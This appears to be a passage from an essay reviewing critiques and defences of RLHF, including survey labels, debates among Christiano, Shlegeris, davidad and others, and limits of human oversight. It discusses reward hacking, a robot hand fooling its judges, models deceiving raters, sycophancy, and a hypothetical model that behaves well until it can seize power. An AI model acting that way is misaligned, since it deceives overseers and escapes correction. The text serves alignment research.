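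Casper and colleagues judge the reward model most harshly. They label only one of its problems tractable, which is that evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive. They give a short reason for each label, so we can check some of them against later results.

One of the tractable problems is that judges may not see everything that matters. In an experiment the survey cites, people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of towards it, because the judges couldn't tell the difference. The suggested remedy is to give judges all the information the policy has. That could have worked for the hand, but someone given the full record of a long software task still can't study all of it in the time available. For long tasks, this problem therefore becomes part of one the survey calls fundamental, that people judge difficult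 work badly. In another study the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Another tractable problem is that attackers can find inputs that make a policy misbehave, and the suggested remedy is to train the policy to withstand them. This remedy has held up fairly well, since OpenAI credits such training with part of GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to prompt injection. But attacks still sometimes succeed, and Casper and colleagues conceded that nobody had managed to certify a model as safe against realistic attacks.

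One problem the survey calls fundamental is that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. When people disagree, the majority's preference wins. But the survey's appendix describes this as a limitation of AI alignment in general, which undermines the label, because replacing RLHF wouldn't remove a limit that every method shares. The results of Gölz and colleagues suggest that only part of the limitation is shared. Nash learning also uses human comparisons and loses less than a single reward does, but no method can recover information that the comparisons never contained.

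The survey also calls reward hacking fundamental, because it will always be possible if the reward model is imperfect. Every experiment on over-optimisation described above is consistent with that. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem milder, but by the survey's definition it would still be fundamental however little harm remained.

A third fundamental problem is that richer feedback takes more effort to collect. Casper and colleagues give an example of what simple comparisons lose. Suppose judges always value answer A at 1. They value answer B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit, and at 0 otherwise. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores A about 0.4 points higher. The loss is real, but the problem is called fundamental because of the effort that richer feedback takes,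 and that effort can change. AI judges can now give detailed assessments with little effort, though they have their own faults.

The labels also rest on two different standards. Casper and colleagues classify judges' careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them, but classify reward models' errors on unfamiliar inputs as fundamental because nobody can eliminate them. If "fundamental" meant "impossible to eliminate", it would also cover successful attacks, and if "tractable" meant "possible to reduce a lot", it would cover several of the fundamental problems. They do mark some cases as marginal. The list is still a good guide to what can go wrong, but readers shouldn't rely much on the count of ten fundamental problems.

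Their practical advice doesn't depend on the labels. They recommend several safety measures that fail in different ways, but warn that such measures may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, explained in 2023 that he had worked on RLHF to make research on harder problems possible. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expects simple versions to have problems, because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well until it had a chance to seize power, when it would be too late to correct it. But more ambitious methods such as debate also learn from judgements that are costly to collect, so someone had to get the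 basic method working first.

Christiano also rejected the complaint that RLHF hides problems by making models look good. He argued that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to study, since researchers can train a model against weak judges and have stronger ones check the results. Wen and colleagues, and later Kenton and colleagues, ran experiments of roughly this kind. Christiano had also expected debate to produce interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later judged that his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100.

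Some critics doubt that RLHF was even a first step. One argued that a person pressing a reward button is the oldest idea in reinforcement learning and the standard example of why alignment is hard. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that learned rewards can be optimised further than earlier rewards before they produce unintended results, and that this is progress if it is one of the things we care about. In a small example from 2017, researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from people's choices.

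Ngo's standard has the advantage that researchers can measure it. Gao and colleagues did so by recording how far a policy could be optimised before its true quality peaked. Aouad and colleagues later found that the gains from more comparisons shrink quickly, which is less encouraging about the rate of progress. The main uncertainty, which Ngo identified, is whether improved rewards could withstand anything like the optimisation needed for AI to do most alignment research.

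Part of that argument was over facts about how people give feedback. The critic had described raters who think about each task for a few seconds. Another researcher pointed out that the raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches, had a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic accepted the correction but didn't think it changed the conclusion.

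### Whether RLHF advanced capabilities more than safety

Another worry is that RLHF has mainly made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Casper and colleagues call this "capabilities capture". Christiano thought the effect was small. He argued that supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well, that others would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that ChatGPT owed its success more to its convenient interface and to how good the underlying model already was.

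The human comparison studies give the critics some support. InstructGPT's lead over its supervised version was larger than "nearly as well" suggests, although part of it may have come from additional data. But comparing pairs of answers can't show how much RLHF sped up the field as a whole.

Christiano and one critic tried to estimate how much ChatGPT sped up AI development. Both were willing to accept that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a total that the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano guessed that its release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it. Even the larger figure would only be an argument against having done the research, and wouldn't affect whether RLHF can make a particular model safer.

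### Narrow and broad versions of RLHF

People who disagree about RLHF may be discussing different plans. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) first considers a plan to build a very powerful AI using RLHF and unaided human judges. He thinks this would probably go badly. Judges can't select for good actions if they don't know which actions are good. They may also be confidently wrong, and their feedback would then reward the model for deceiving them.

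A broader plan is to give the judges AI assistance and also train the model on inputs from people trying to make it misbehave. Shlegeris expects much of the best alignment research to take this form.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, replied that two of the questions have obvious answers: narrow RLHF isn't sufficient for alignment, and RLHF in a very broad sense is useful. Others have since credited him with this distinction, calling the two kinds "vanilla" and "broadly construed" RLHF. He thought the question that matters for deciding what to work on is whether methods built on RLHF are promising, and he complained that Shlegeris had given little argument that they are.

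After agreeing on definitions, researchers still had a factual dispute about whether reinforcement learning is a riskier way to use human feedback than filtering, such as best-of-n sampling. Davidad argued that raters prefer an impressive made-up answer to an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, an answer that sounds well reasoned is more likely to be right. He argued that filtering preserves this connection, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever makes an answer sound good without making it more accurate.

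Sam Marks and two other researchers constructed a toy example of how this could happen. A model divides its weight among three parts. One makes answers both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. Suppose the parts start with equal weights and contribute 1, 1 and 2 points on average, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
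| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Filtering for a persuasiveness of at least 2 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 2.0 | 0 |

Filtering makes the answers more truthful as well as more persuasive, but only about one answer in 59 passes. Reinforcement learning makes the answers about as persuasive without discarding any, by putting all the weight on the third part, which does not make them more truthful.

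Shlegeris pointed out that with the KL penalty, the ideal policy only reweights the starting model's answers, so there is no general reason to expect RLHF to give worse results than filtering. Davidad had not realised that InstructGPT's training included this kind of penalty, and said that learning this made him feel slightly better about RLHF. Marks doubted that the toy example explains real over-optimisation, because over-optimisation happens with filtering too.

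Gao and colleagues' experiments support Shlegeris here. When filtering and reinforcement learning reached the same score on the learned reward, their true scores were similar. But davidad objected that "true" in those experiments meant agreement with a model trained on raters' choices. He was concerned about the gap between those choices and what a group of researchers would conclude with unlimited time. To settle this, someone would have to train one model with RLHF, filter the answers of another until raters approved of both equally often, and compare how many of the approved answers were correct.

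### Helpful, honest and harmless as aims

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that better judges and stronger penalties don't help if the aims themselves are inadequate. Their paper, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, combines computer science, philosophy and system safety (the study of accidents in complex engineered systems). They accept that RLHF has improved language models but call it "deeply insufficient" for making AI safe and ethical.

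They argue that the three aims are too vague to guarantee much. Bai and colleagues, for instance, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Comparisons make this worse, because the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. Workers also judge answers in isolation, but much of the harm from AI depends on who uses it and for what.

If helpfulness means doing what the user asks, it leaves out the help that someone gives by questioning the request. Training for helpfulness also makes models sound more human. A model that writes "I'm sorry" may seem to have feelings, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues worry that people will trust such systems too much or treat them as confidants.

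On honesty, they argue that a language model can't express appropriate uncertainty because it can't examine its own workings. It may write "I'm not sure" only because those words are likely to come next. This seems too strong. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. So the model must have had some usable information about its own reliability before RLHF, and the training made that information less available, a fault that better training might correct.

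Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also ask whose values the model learns. Raters may choose what they expect a Western employer to want, and even sincere choices record only what some people thought at a particular time. As values change, someone has to decide which changes justify retraining. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) treats reasonable moral disagreement as a problem for RLHF and connects it with political legitimacy.

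These complaints stem from what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software can do so many things that its designers can't work out everything it should and shouldn't do. Agreeing with a user may be right in one conversation and dangerous in another, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that any amount of RLHF could teach a general assistant to tell the difference reliably. They want developers to design institutions and procedures along with the technology, so that the people a system affects have a say in how it works.

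Their 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, was harsher. It called RLHF "woefully insufficient" and purely technical value alignment "an impossible task", and urged researchers to stop building or relying on large general-purpose models. The published version makes the more defensible claim that value alignment is "misconceived" if people treat it as mostly technical.

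Developers have partly answered the charge of vagueness by writing down principles and publishing rules for how their models should behave. But companies still write those rules, so it remains unclear whose values they express. The GPT-4o episode supports the argument about institutions, because OpenAI responded by changing how it decides on releases as well as how it trains its models.

The critique is weaker on sycophancy. It cites Sharma and colleagues as showing that people and reward models prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones, but their study found this only some of the time. Much of the rest of the critique would apply to any method of training a general assistant, so it is evidence that RLHF is insufficient rather than fragile. The disagreement is also partly about what "aligned" means. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model to a specific group's preferences,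 and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would say that this is not enough to call a model aligned.

### Systems beyond human judgement

Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, separates RLHF's immediate problems in chatbots from more speculative problems with agents. Predictions about RLHF are hard to compare without a distinction like this, because a method could work for a chatbot and fail for an AI that outperforms every expert.

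Optimists don't generally expect unaided raters to supervise that kind of AI. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 paper, describes two ways to get past the limits of human judgement. The first, scalable oversight, relies on work being easier to check than to do. An AI assistant can make checking easier still, and the assistant's own work should in turn be easier to check. The second is to train a model on tasks people can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to harder ones. Leike calls the extreme version of this, in which developers collect a lot of feedback and hope for the best, "RLHF YOLO".

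Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also builds on human oversight with AI assistance, and adds monitoring and access controls in case the model is misaligned anyway. The researchers assume AI abilities won't jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow. If they are right, developers will have a chance to find problems in one generation of models and fix them before the next.

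Christiano is optimistic partly because he doubts the opposing arguments. He wrote that almost all of them apply only to systems above human level, and that they leave open how far above. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the arguments made such deception plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence instead of 50%.

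Developers have also come to rely less on human preferences. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture in Lambert's course, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as in choosing the better poem or the kinder tone. Where a program can check the answer, they can use that check instead. This relieves human judges of some work, but it doesn't help with a long legal argument or a political recommendation, which can be badly wrong in ways no program can detect.

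Pessimists start from the fact that feedback works only while the model can't fool the people giving it. Over a decade ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described what might happen with a reward button. The button works well on a weak AI, but a cleverer one has a reason to claim that the button has made it moral, and a superhuman one takes control of the button. On this view, good behaviour in today's models is poor evidence about later ones, because a model that pursued only the reward would behave just as well for as long as that was the way to get it.

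Shlegeris similarly argues that even perfect feedback could fail. A model that waits for an opportunity to seize power does nothing wrong until then, so even a judge who never makes a mistake has nothing to penalize. But as a commenter on his post noted, this would defeat any method that rewards only a model's outputs. The problem is therefore a reason to add something that doesn't depend on outputs, rather than to switch to another way of scoring them.

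A more recent pessimist, Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, calls RLHF indispensable for now but compares it to keeping order in a city using only the police. Chai would instead build an AI from separate modules that compete for resources, arranged so that a module that misbehaves is worse off. The argument is conceptual and partly overstated. Chai writes that a model with only this kind of training is "one clever prompt away from misalignment", but about three quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's November competition never broke a model. The police comparison is also imperfect, because a trained model keeps its habits after the raters have gone. It fits better where behaviour depends on who is grading, as o3's honesty did.

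Chai's argument about autonomy is stronger. An agent that takes thousands of steps gets much less human attention per step than a chatbot does per answer, so supervision is weakest where mistakes can do the most damage. The argument already applies to long software tasks and doesn't depend on the AI being superhuman.

Some of the pessimists' claims have become more precise. AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an interview about work by Lang and colleagues, describes the work's aim as showing mathematically how failures that people had only speculated about could arise in RLHF. The resulting theorem doesn't assume that the model is superhuman. The prediction that a model would behave well until it could seize power has had no comparable test, and a realistic test would be dangerous to run.

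Both sides mostly expect unaided human ratings to fail for an AI far beyond human ability. They disagree more sharply about systems slightly better than people. Christiano thinks debate and related methods could plausibly align those, and Ngo's standard was whether rewards can keep working long enough for AI to take over most alignment research. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagree with this kind of plan. Rob Bensinger, who works with them, describes OpenAI's version as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

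Some pessimism is about a lack of effort. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post, says that RLHF works well on current models but is unlikely to work on superhuman ones. It argues that too few people were working on the problem, with about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team at a company of about 400. More researchers could address that complaint but not Yudkowsky's.

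Experiments can test part of the disagreement by widening the gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervises. If AI assistance kept the trained model accurate as the gap grew, the optimists' plan would look more credible. Results so far are mixed. Debate has recovered only part of the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge, and AI critics have helped some pairings of models but not others. A pessimist could accept much better results and still object that the models tested had no incentive to deceive the judge.
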